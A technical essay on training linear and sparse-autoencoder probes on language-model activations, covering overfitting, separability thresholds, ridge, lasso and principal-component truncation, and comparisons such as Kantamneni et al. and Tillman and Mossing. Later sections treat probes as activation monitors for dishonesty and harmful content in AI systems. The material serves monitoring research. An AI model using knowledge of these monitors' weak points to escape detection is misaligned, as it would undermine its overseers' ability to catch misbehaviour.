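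Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often have a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, and researchers often train probes on about 1,000 examples. A linear probe on all the coordinates can then reach 100 per cent training accuracy, whether the labels are true, shuffled or chosen by coin flips. This is possible because the probe has 4,096 weights and only 1,000 equations to satisfy, one for each example. As long as the activation vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights gives every example the output its label requires.

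Many boundaries can also separate the same training data perfectly. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) called a new point ambiguous if some of these boundaries would put it in different classes. If every separable labelling is equally likely, nearly all new points are ambiguous until there are about two training examples per dimension, and about half are still ambiguous at three per dimension.

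Cover noted that his analysis left out two things that help in practice. Real examples of one category tend to lie close together, and training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. So a probe that separates its training data perfectly can still do well on new data, though its training accuracy is no evidence that it will.

Cover's threshold of two examples per feature applies to balanced labels that are independent of the features. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends it to logistic regression with labels that depend on the features. Logistic regression fits the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If a boundary separates the classes perfectly, no such weights exist, because doubling any weights that separate the classes makes the labels more probable. Without a penalty, the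 weights grow until the software stops, and the probe's predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 even for examples it gets wrong.

For normally distributed features, Candès and Sur proved that separability has a sharp threshold in p/n. When p and n are large, the classes are almost certainly separable above the threshold and almost certainly overlap below it. The threshold is 0.5 when the labels are balanced and unrelated to the features, as in Cover's result. It falls as the features become more informative or the classes less balanced, so more examples are needed to prevent separation. When 90 per cent of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no information, the threshold is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples and these uninformative features and unbalanced labels, the classes always overlapped when p/n was below 0.24 and were always separable when it was above 0.28.

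With 768 features, balanced random labels stop being separable at about 1,500 examples, and random labels split 90 to 10 at about 3,000. With 20 features, the thresholds are about 40 and 80. So if a researcher has 2,000 examples labeled for a rare property, the small probe may have well-defined weights while the full probe needs a penalty to have them.

These thresholds don't depend on correlations between the features. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends them from normal distributions to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with heavier tails, and to other models for yes-or-no outcomes.

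Which probe will do better on new data again depends on how much signal the omitted features carry, so separability alone doesn't determine it. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) studies linear classifiers trained on part of the available features and finds double descent there too. It considers one case in which every feature contributes equally and another in which later features contribute less and less. As with least squares, a small probe has a better chance in the second case, because its first few features carry most of the signal.

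The peak is less pronounced for classifiers than for regressions when researchers report accuracy or AUC. Large errors in the weights can make squared error arbitrarily large, but they can only push a classifier's accuracy or AUC towards chance. A full classifier in the same position as the regression with an R-squared of −3.6 might have an accuracy not far above chance.

### What correlated features change

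In the worked example, 20 features chosen at random would on average carry only 20/768 of the signal, or about 0.016 of the target's variance. But random subsets of real neurons often do nearly as well as selected ones. Real neurons are therefore far from independent, which changes how much signal is lost when features are left out.

If two features are correlated, one can partly stand in for the other. Hastie and colleagues show that, for jointly normal features, only the part of the omitted signal that the kept features cannot predict counts as extra noise. The error formula stays the same, except that ω refers only to that part. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues describe the same effect for probes on principal components in *Optimal Representation Size* (2026). They write that the probe cannot detect the omitted signal when features are independent, but that the remaining components carry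 part of it when features are correlated. In their model too, the variance of the fitted weights peaks when the number of components equals the number of labelled examples.

Correlation between features doesn't change how well an unpenalised full probe predicts, as long as examples outnumber features. The full probe omits no signal, so correlation can't help it recover any. The prediction error from estimating its weights also stays the same, because rotating or stretching the features changes the weights that least squares finds but not its predictions. Activations often have a decaying spectrum, which means that a few directions hold most of the variance. The full probe still has to estimate a weight for each weak direction, and doing so adds as much prediction error as it does for a strong one. Hastie and colleagues show that correlation has no effect on the full probe's error in large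 samples, without assuming normally distributed features.

Correlation therefore favours the small probe. If the 20 features in the worked example can predict half of the omitted signal, ω falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the full probe needs 6,753 examples instead of 3,761 to match the small one. If ω falls to 0.01, the full probe needs 30,689.

But the differences at those larger sample sizes are small. With ω at 0.01 and 20,000 examples, the expected R-squared is 0.590 for the small probe and 0.584 for the full probe. This fits the near-ties in the published comparisons on neurons. With only 1,000 examples, the small probe in this example would have an R-squared of 0.58 and the full probe −0.73.

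When features outnumber examples, a decaying spectrum can help the full probe a lot. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which the target depends on a few hidden variables and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. In a case they plot with 20 hidden variables and 400 examples, the error peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples (p = n). It then keeps falling as they add features, because the noise averages out as it does across redundant neurons. A full probe on several thousand correlated activations can therefore work well even with fewer examples than activations.

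This depends on which directions carry the signal. In the hidden-variable model, the directions in which the features vary most are also the ones that predict the target. If the signal is instead spread evenly over high- and low-variance directions, the error behaves much as it does for independent features. Different properties of a text may be encoded in different directions of the same activation space, so a full probe trained on too few examples could do well on one property and badly on another.

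In their work on predicting false answers, Derogar Odolou and colleagues had about 9,700 training examples from TriviaQA, so a probe on 4,096 activations had 0.42 features per example. That ratio is well above the point at which uninformative features can separate labels split 90 to 10, and not far below the point for balanced labels. Their penalty kept the weights finite, but error in estimating so many weights probably helps explain why their linear probes did best with only a few hundred neurons.

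### How more data changes one probe's score

Few interpretability papers report how a probe's score changes with the amount of training data. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is an exception. It examines whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small network of states and chose between two starting actions, A and B, each leading down its own branch. Sion calls each description a world. Just before the model answered, he recorded its 5,376-coordinate activation vector and trained a probe to pick out particular states from a list of candidates.

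To check that the probe was sensitive enough, the study tested whether it could identify the first state on the branch the model chose. There were 12 candidates, so guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. The prompt gave this state explicitly, so a probe that couldn't find it would be unlikely to detect anything about the rejected branch.

The control score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training worlds to 0.621 with about 421 and 0.752 with about 852. The language model and the number of coordinates stayed the same, so the increase shows how much the smaller training sets had lowered the probe's score. After Sion added more worlds, the score reached 0.886 on a fresh set of test worlds.

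Sion's scores show how the outcome of comparing a small probe with a full one could depend on sample size. A small probe that scored 0.6 at every sample size would have done much better than his probe at 218 worlds, roughly the same at 421 and clearly worse at 852. This comparison is hypothetical, because Sion didn't train a small probe. The formulas above also don't predict his scores, because his probe compares the activation vector with a vector for each candidate and has a built-in limit on its complexity.

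An earlier version of the experiment shows the overfitting directly. Sion trained four auxiliary probes on 2,625 worlds to pick particular states from six candidates. They were right in 80 to 93 per cent of their training worlds but in only 24 to 31 per cent of new ones, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Part of the gap between training and new worlds came from how he had represented the candidates, which made their names hard for a probe to decode.

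Sample size also affected what Sion could conclude about the rejected branch. In the first round of the later experiment, the probe answered a two-way question about that branch correctly 47.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Sion treated this result as inconclusive because the probe's control score was 0.399, well below the 0.80 he had required in advance. With the larger training set, the probe passed the control and scored 52.1 per cent on the rejected branch, still not reliably above chance. He could then conclude that a probe able to read the chosen branch had failed to find the rejected one.

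## Do dimension reduction and regularisation remove the effect?

The full probe collapsed in the worked example because it had to learn 768 weights without regularisation. Few researchers would fit a probe that way with 1,000 examples. They would first reduce the number of inputs or penalise large weights, and either method can help the full probe a great deal. But it may still do worse than a well-chosen small probe, depending on how the signal is spread across the features and whether the chosen method suits that pattern.

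### Keeping only the leading principal components

One way to restrain a full probe is to replace the p activations with their first m principal components and fit the probe on those. A researcher can compute the components from unlabelled text, which is plentiful.

Njaradi and colleagues analyse this as a two-stage process. The first stage finds principal components in unlabelled inputs, and the second fits a least-squares probe on the top m components using n labelled examples. In their model, activations have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is larger. They split the probe's error into three parts, in addition to the noise in the target.

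The first part is the missing signal. It includes the signal in the discarded directions and, if m is larger than n, the signal in the retained directions that n examples cannot determine.

The second is leaked signal. Principal components estimated from a finite sample are slightly correlated, unlike the true components, so some of the discarded signal can leak into the probe's estimated effects for the components it kept. This part stayed small in the settings Njaradi and colleagues examined.

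The third is variance, the error from imperfect weights. It equals the sum of the noise and any discarded signal that acts as noise, multiplied by a factor that depends only on m/n. When m is below n, that factor is m/(n − m), the large-sample version of the estimation error in the previous section. With 1,000 examples, going from 768 components to 100 lowers the factor from 3.3 to 0.11.

The best m depends on how much data there is at each stage. For a target that follows the high-variance direction, Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes:

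- When both labelled and unlabelled examples are scarce, the estimated components are unreliable, and it is best to keep them all.
- When unlabelled examples are plentiful and labelled ones are scarce, it is best to keep only a few.
- When labelled examples are plentiful, the probe can afford to learn nearly all the weights, and discarding components gains little.

They argue that probes on large language models usually fall in the second regime.

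Their results also show where the third regime begins. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise, and let a be the share of the target's squared weights that lies along the high-variance direction. With unlimited unlabelled data, keeping every component beats dropping the last few if

n/p > 1 + 1 / (S × (1 − a))

With 500 features and a = 0.75, that takes about 720 labelled examples when S is 9 and 2,500 when S is 1.

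A weakness of truncation is that it ranks directions by variance rather than by relevance to the property. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with 30 features, 15 with a variance of 10 and 15 with a variance of 1. Nearly all the signal is in one of the low-variance features. A probe on the top 15 components could capture only 9 per cent of the signal, however much data it had.

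Truncation doesn't help in the worked example either. All 768 features have the same variance, so the principal components are no better than random directions, and each carries about 0.0008 of the target's variance on average. With 1,000 examples, estimating each weight adds 0.001 to the error, which is more than a component removes on average, so the best number of components is zero. With 3,000 examples, each component removes more error than estimating its weight adds, so the best number is 768. In this example, truncation therefore never beats the better of using all the features and predicting the mean.

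### Principal components in Pythia

Njaradi and colleagues tested their predictions on Pythia-70M, whose final layer has 512 coordinates. They computed principal components from up to 102,400 passages of the model's pretraining text. They trained linear probes on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The probes used between 100 and 67,349 training sentences and 14 values of m from 2 to 512. They repeated this for ten checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

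With 2,000 training sentences, probes on the longer-trained checkpoints did best with an intermediate number of components, whereas with the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising up to all 512 components. Both results fit the theory.

With only about 100 sentences, the best m was high again. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that sentiment is only weakly aligned with the leading directions, so the first few components miss it. Double descent may also contribute, since 512 components are well past the peak at m = n. But the best m varied more between runs at this size than at any other, so the result is not very reliable.

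They also report that a probe with a tuned number of components always matched or beat a probe on the full space. The tuned probe could hardly have done worse, because they chose m by accuracy on the same 872 sentences they used for the comparison, and the options included all 512 components. The size of the advantage is more informative, since it was largest for small and medium-sized training sets, where truncation should help most according to the theory.

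They then extended the test to nine datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and to Pythia-410M, whose representations have 1,024 coordinates. To lower the signal-to-noise ratio, they replaced some training labels with random ones. The table lists the datasets from largest to smallest and gives the average best m with clean labels and with 80 per cent of labels replaced, using components from the pretraining text.

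| Dataset and task | 70M, clean | 70M, 80% random | 410M, clean | 410M, 80% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 432 | 306 | 839 | 507 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 341 | 184 | 734 | 297 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 334 | 192 | 665 | 315 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 327 | 154 | 602 | 253 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 14 | 14 | 61 | 22 |
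| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 276 | 117 | 585 | 191 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 35 | 23 | 62 | 55 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 128 | 113 | 262 | 187 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 12 | 37 | 9 | 49 |

Noisier labels generally lowered the best m, as the theory predicts, but on WNLI they raised it in both models. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to WNLI's small size (634 training examples) and to validation sentences that repeat training sentences with the opposite label.

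Dataset size does not explain the whole table. CoLA has more training examples than STS-B, but its best m on the smaller model was 14, compared with 276 for STS-B. A weak signal would lower the best m, and a 70-million-parameter model may represent grammaticality poorly. So a low best m can mean that a property is hard to read from the activations, rather than that the network stores it compactly.

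### How ridge regression restrains a probe

Truncation either keeps a direction or drops it. Ridge regression keeps every direction but shrinks the weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0, this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows, all the weights approach zero.

The effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the training data. Let b be the sum of the squared values that the training examples take along one component. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight for that component by

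b / (b + λ)

This factor is close to 1 for directions in which the training examples vary a lot, and close to 0 for directions in which they hardly vary. The directions with little variation give an unpenalised probe its very large weights near p = n.

The sum of these factors over the components is the probe's effective degrees of freedom. With no penalty and at least as many examples as features, this equals the number of features, and it falls towards zero as the penalty grows. A ridge probe on 768 features with 400 effective degrees of freedom is about as flexible as an unpenalised probe on 400 features, though it spreads that flexibility over all 768.

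Ridge and truncation do much the same job, so using one reduces the need for the other. When Njaradi and colleagues added a ridge penalty to their model, truncation helped in a smaller range of cases, which shrank further as they strengthened the penalty.

### Tuned ridge in the worked example

For independent features with equal variance, the best penalty has a simple form. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that it is

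λ = p × (noise variance) / (signal variance)

whatever the number of examples. In the worked example, this is 768 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 512. With 1,000 examples, b ranges from about 15 to about 3,500, so ridge keeps 87 per cent of the weight in the strongest direction and only 3 per cent in the weakest.

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the error that ridge reaches with this penalty when p and n are both large. If S is the signal variance divided by the noise variance σ², and c = S × (n − p)/p, then

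error = (σ² / 2) × (1 − c + √((1 + c)² + 4S))

Here S is 1.5. With 1,000 examples, c is 0.453 and the error is 0.679, which gives an R-squared of 0.32. The table compares this probe with the two unpenalised ones.

| Training examples (n) | Full probe, no penalty | Full probe, best ridge penalty | Effective degrees of freedom with ridge | Small probe, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | −3.6 | 0.25 | 325 | 0.49 |
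| 1,000 | −0.73 | 0.32 | 411 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 631 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 687 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 748 | 0.50 |

With the penalty, the collapse disappears and more data always helps the full probe. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any linear signal when the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, even if the penalty is larger than optimal.

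With ridge, the small probe still wins by 0.17 at 1,000 examples. The full probe needs about 3,100 examples to match it, compared with 3,761 without a penalty. So in this example, ridge shrinks the small probe's lead a lot but lowers the crossover point by less than a fifth.

At 1,000 examples, the ridge probe's error exceeds the noise by 0.28. About 0.11 of this comes from noise in the weights, compared with 1.33 without a penalty. The other 0.17 comes from the penalty shrinking real signal. For the small probe, leaving out 748 features adds 0.10 to the error, and noise in its weights adds only 0.01.

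Ridge can't do better because it can't use the fact that 20 features hold most of the signal. Nakkiran and colleagues show that when features are independent and have equal variance, the expected error of ridge depends on the true weights only through the sum of their squares, so the same amount of signal spread evenly over all 768 features would give the same expected error. The small probe amounts to a full probe with no penalty on 20 weights and an infinite penalty on the other 748, and a single value of λ can't reproduce that.

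### Why both probes need their own penalty

The best penalty also differs between the two probes. The small probe has 20 features, a signal variance of 0.5 and an effective noise variance of 0.5, so its best λ is 20, compared with 512 for the full probe. With 1,000 examples, ridge at λ = 20 leaves the small probe's R-squared at 0.49 but gives the full probe −0.22. Using λ = 512 for both gives 0.44 for the small probe and 0.32 for the full probe.

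The small probe does better in both cases, but its lead is 0.71 in one and 0.12 in the other. A researcher who uses one penalty for every probe size can therefore produce a large reversal by choosing a penalty that suits small probes. This matters for the earlier results on phrase structure and false answers, because those researchers used one penalty throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that no single penalty was best for every width of neural network in their image-classification experiments.

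Choosing a separate penalty takes little compute. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the probe on all the examples but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every example, but for ridge a formula gives the same answer from a single fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent features and large samples, a penalty chosen this way does as well as the best possible one.

### When tuned ridge is enough

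Nakkiran and colleagues also consider a ridge probe given d random directions from a larger space of independent features. They prove that if the penalty is tuned separately for each d, the expected error never rises as d grows, which seems to rule out the small-probe effect.

The result applies to random directions, but not to features that a researcher has chosen because they carry the signal. Adding features to such a set can hurt even a tuned probe. Hastie and colleagues study an example with independent features, where the first ones carry most of the signal and later ones carry progressively less. With a signal variance of 5 and a noise variance of 1, the error of tuned ridge is 4.2 when there are as many features as examples. It rises to 4.5 with twice as many features as examples and to 5.6 with ten times as many, not much better than the 6.0 from predicting the mean.

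Correlated features can remove the problem. In the hidden-variable model from the previous section, where every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few variables, the error of tuned ridge falls steadily as the number of features grows. With many more features than examples, the best penalty approaches zero, because the independent noise in the features already penalises large weights as ridge does.

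Ridge therefore works best when the signal is spread over many features or follows the directions of high variance. Dobriban and Wager assume that every feature has a small, independent random effect on the target, which suits ridge well. They cite document classification, where ridge-penalised models that use every word in the dictionary work reliably even when there are far more words than documents. If the signal in language-model activations is spread out in a similar way, a tuned full probe should rarely lose by much, which fits the near-ties on neurons.

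Classifier performance is harder to predict than regression performance. Dobriban and Wager compared two sets of correlated features that looked equally difficult by a standard measure, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Ridge regression did about equally well on both, but a ridge-penalised classifier made many more errors on one than on the other. The ridge penalty follows from their assumption about the signal in regression, but they describe it as only a heuristic for classification.

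Even with the best penalty λ, ridge regression can get worse with more data if some features are much noisier than others. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two features. In 98 per cent of examples, only the first feature is active and the target is 1. In the rest, only the second is active and the target is randomly 20 or −20. With the best λ, the error rises slightly, from below 8.16 with one training example to above 8.17 with two. This happens because the second feature needs a heavy penalty and the first a light one, but ridge applies the same λ to both.

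### The lasso and best-subset selection

Some methods start with all the features and drop some of them while fitting the probe. Best-subset selection tries every set of k features and keeps the one that fits the training data best. The lasso gets a similar result with much less computation by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the sum of their squares.

These penalties differ most clearly when the features are independent. Ridge multiplies every weight by roughly the same factor, so none becomes exactly zero. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets to zero any weight that would cross it. Best-subset selection keeps the largest weights unchanged and removes the rest. Because the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, researchers often use it only to choose features and then refit an ordinary probe on them.

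A regularisation path shows how a probe's weights change as the penalty varies. At a high enough penalty, every lasso weight is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the probe, usually starting with those most strongly related to the target, and some may later leave. The path ends at the unpenalised full probe. A ridge path has the same endpoints, but all its features are present from the start and their weights grow together.

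The lasso and best-subset selection can exploit a signal concentrated in a few features, but they have to find those features first. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 features out of 768, and some of the wrong sets will fit the training data well by chance. The cost of the search grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is roughly k log(p/k). The extra error is therefore of order

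(effective noise variance) × k log(p/k) / n

In the worked example with 1,000 examples, this is 0.5 × 20 × log(38.4) / 1,000, or about 0.04, though the exact figure depends on the method and could be twice as large. Either way, it is several times the 0.01 that the small probe loses by estimating its weights. It would lower the probe's R-squared from 0.49 to between 0.41 and 0.46, which is still higher than the 0.32 from tuned ridge. With 3,000 examples, the search would lower R-squared by at least 0.01, which is more than the small probe's lead of 0.003.

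A simpler method shows how quickly the search becomes unreliable with fewer examples. Suppose the 20 strong features share their signal equally, and a researcher keeps the 20 features that correlate best with the target in the training data. With 1,000 examples, about 19 of those kept will be strong features. With 200, only about 8 will be, and those 8 account for about 0.2 of the target's variance. In the previous section, the small probe reached an R-squared of 0.44 at 200 examples only because the researcher knew the strong features in advance.

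These methods also make the distinction between a full probe and a small one less clear. A lasso probe receives all 768 features but may use only 20. If a researcher chooses a small probe's features from the same training data, that selection adds error, just as it does in the lasso, so the small probe has no built-in advantage over a well-tuned lasso on all the features. The reversal against ridge then reflects the two methods' different assumptions about how the signal is distributed, and isn't evidence that the extra features are harmful in themselves.

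### How to read a regularisation path

A researcher can use a path as evidence about a representation by plotting the held-out score against the number of features with non-zero weights. The curve usually has one of three shapes.

If the score keeps rising until the probe uses nearly every feature, the optimum is dense, and even the weaker features add more signal than estimation error. They may each carry a different part of the property, or they may be noisy copies whose errors average out. A linear probe reads a single direction however many neurons contribute to it, so a dense optimum doesn't mean that the property takes up many dimensions. If the activation space were rotated to make this direction an axis, a single feature would be enough.

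Ridge makes the same predictions before and after such a rotation, but the lasso and best-subset selection are sensitive to it because they depend on which coordinates are zero. A sparse optimum is therefore always relative to a particular set of features, such as neurons or SAE latents.

If the score peaks at a small number of features and then falls, the optimum is sparse, but the remaining features may still carry signal. There may just be too little data to estimate their weights well enough to improve the score. In the worked example, with 1,000 training examples, the best choice is close to the 20 strong features, although the other 748 hold a sixth of the signal. With 5,000, tuned ridge on all 768 does better. The representation is the same in both cases, so a researcher studying it should plot the path at several training-set sizes and see whether the peak moves.

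The curve can also level off early and stay flat, meaning that many probe sizes do about equally well. This is common when features are redundant. Researchers often choose the smallest probe whose score is within one standard error of the best. This is a sensible way to get a simple probe, but it favours small probes by design, so a small k chosen this way is weak evidence that the property is sparse. The chosen features may not be special either, because the lasso tends to keep one of several near-copies more or less arbitrarily and might keep another if the training set changed slightly. Refitting the path on resampled data shows how stable the choice is.

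### A current example of truncation

Recent interpretability work often uses some form of restriction without comparing alternatives. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal features of a language model cause a probe to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. For each concept, the probe's direction is the average activation vector for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. This leaves very little room for overfitting, because it doesn't involve estimating how the activations correlate with one another. As its penalty grows, the ridge-penalised classifier studied by Dobriban and Wager approaches this same direction.

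Palit and colleagues used a different direction to measure accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per layer. They kept the top 200 principal components and corrected the difference in means for the correlations among them. These correlations are much easier to estimate than those among all the activations, because a correlation table has about 20,000 distinct entries for 200 components and about 2.7 million for 2,304 activations.

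They say they truncate because 2,304 is well above their number of training examples. However, they also report 10,000 examples per concept with an 80/20 split, which leaves 8,000 for training. Truncating can still make sense at that size. By the least-squares formula, which applies only roughly to a classifier, learning 2,304 weights from 8,000 examples would raise the error by about 40 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for 200 weights. But they don't report a tuned probe on all 2,304 activations, so we can't tell from their accuracy scores how much of each concept the other 2,104 components carry.

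## Do sparse autoencoder probes beat dense probes?

The earliest broad test looked promising for SAE probes, but most later comparisons favour full probes on the raw activations, often called dense probes. In principle, SAE latents ought to suit small probes better than neurons do. If a single latent represents the property of interest, a probe needs only one weight, whereas a dense probe has to learn thousands. That could be a large advantage when there are few training examples.

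### A promising two-week sprint

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. It grew out of a two-week research sprint in which Kantamneni and Engels trained probes on more than 60 yes-or-no text-classification datasets. They used the 3,584-dimensional residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and an SAE with about a million latents, around 193 of them active for a typical token. For each dataset, they kept the 100 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples.

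They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and compared the SAE probe with the best of five methods that used the raw activations. The SAE probe had the higher test AUC in 27 per cent of all comparisons, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The margins were largest at small training sizes, whether the SAE probe won or lost. It tended to do better on datasets where a single latent could do the task.

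That pattern makes sense if an SAE acts as dimension reduction. Although it turns 3,584 numbers into a million, most latents never become active on a narrow dataset. Which ones do depends on what the encoder learned from general text. In one sentiment experiment with about 1,000 examples, only two latents of an early-layer SAE were ever active, so a probe on its latents could not fit even its training data well. As with truncation to principal components, the reduction helps if the surviving features carry the property and hurts otherwise.

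### The quiver of arrows

For the full paper, the team expanded the collection to 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, kept the top 16 or 128 latents at the last token of each text, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

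The baselines used the raw activations at the same token. They were logistic regression with a ridge penalty, unpenalised logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method had ten possible settings, and validation scores determined which one to use.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". It simulates a practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation AUC from several and uses it on new data. The researchers ran the comparison once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures the benefit of having SAE probes available.

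That change can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The practitioner would switch to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and lose 0.01 on test data.

A method that wins on a third of datasets is useful only if a practitioner can tell in advance which datasets those are. The quiver tests for this, whereas a count of wins on test data does not. But each SAE probe added to the quiver is another chance to pick a method that got lucky on the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also compared test scores directly, and SAE probes still did worse on average. They chose the SAEs and values of k by average test score, which if anything favoured the SAE probes.

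### Results in standard and difficult conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the quiver picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. Ridge-penalised logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC.

The full probe did well even though it had at least 3.5 times as many weights as training examples, so without a penalty it could have fitted any labels. With a tuned penalty, it usually beat probes on 100 principal components or 128 SAE latents. On almost every dataset, the SAE probes' AUC also kept rising as the number of latents, k, increased from 1 to 512.

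Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four conditions in which they thought a few meaningful latents might help more.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
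| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | Ridge-penalised full probe against a 128-latent probe | No gain on average |
| Distribution shift | Translated, altered or harder test texts for 8 datasets | Ridge-penalised full probe against one SAE probe | Full probe usually better |

They couldn't use the quiver for the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes also didn't improve results on Llama-3.1-8B, either in standard conditions or in the first three difficult ones.

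Results from the smallest training sets are hard to interpret. With so few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The quiver often picked SAE probes at these sizes, but mostly because of this tie-breaking rule.

The grammaticality dataset CoLA provided the clearest case of a small probe being less affected by bad labels. Three large language models judged 1,000 of its sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label on 25 per cent. On these disputed sentences, a one-latent probe agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and the 128-latent probe agreed considerably more often than the full probe. A small probe has less capacity to learn labelling errors. But all three probes had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the one-latent probe must have done worse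 on the sentences whose original labels were right.

Distribution shift revealed that some latents were narrower than they looked. One latent detected "living room" in English with a test AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### What changed between the sprint and the paper

The sprint ended by recommending SAE probes when data is scarce or labels are noisy, but the paper withdrew that recommendation. The sprint had already used a tuned penalty for logistic regression on the raw activations, so better regularisation of the full probe probably doesn't explain the change.

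Stronger baselines don't explain the change for scarce data either. The sprint and the paper used the same five kinds of baseline, but the sprint picked the best one by test score, which made the baseline look better than a practitioner could expect. The paper picked it by validation score, which favors the baseline less.

The SAE probes changed more. In the sprint, Kantamneni and Engels chose the widest SAE because it beat the baselines most often on test data, and they used a ridge penalty on its latents. In the paper, they included several SAEs, used a lasso penalty and selected probes by validation score. They also nearly doubled the number of datasets.

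The sprint and the paper probably differ most in what they measured. The sprint emphasised how often SAE probes won, and even its best figure for scarce data, 35 per cent, meant that they usually lost or tied. The paper measured the average change in AUC from having SAE probes available, and wins and losses can cancel in an average. The same applies to label noise, where the SAE probe still had the higher test AUC on many of the paper's datasets. The sprint's tests also used 300 examples each. If half are positive, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so some wins would happen by luck (though two probes tested on the same examples share part of that error). Several choices changed together, so we can't tell how much each one mattered.

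### When only the positive examples are scarce

Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and only a few bad ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this case for spam and dishonesty detection. They trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

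The extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty across the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. Easily obtained negative examples can therefore partly make up for a shortage of positive ones without changing the features.

These averages don't show whether SAE probes did better than full ones. The SAE probes also weren't especially small, since each received 1,024 latents. For their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalties in advance, reasoning that someone with three positive examples can't spare one for validation. That is realistic, but a fixed penalty may suit one kind of probe better than another.

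### Reading every token instead of the last one

Some reported wins for SAE probes come from giving them more of the text. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of them, up from 2.2 per cent.

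However, the full probe still used only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate across tokens works poorly, because a large value of one coordinate has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an attention-pooled probe, which learns one direction to weight the tokens and another to detect the property. When they added this probe to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

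Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got results more favourable to SAE probes at OpenAI. They probed GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, and taking each latent's maximum over tokens, then keeping the top 1,000 latents, generally worked best. With the largest training set, 10 latents were competitive for harassment.

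Pooled SAE probes generally beat a full probe on the last token, except on sentiment with little training data, where the last token held most of the signal and the other tokens seemed to add noise. Tillman and Mossing tuned the penalty strength for both kinds of probe, and switching between lasso and ridge made no difference. Pooling made a large difference for the SAE probes, but Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations, so it is unclear whether the advantage came from the latents or from reading the whole text.

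They also found that the most data-efficient method was generally to add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and train a probe on all of the last token's raw activations. When trained on English and tested on other languages, this probe generalised relatively well, while the pooled SAE probes generalised poorly.

### A deployment where SAE probes won

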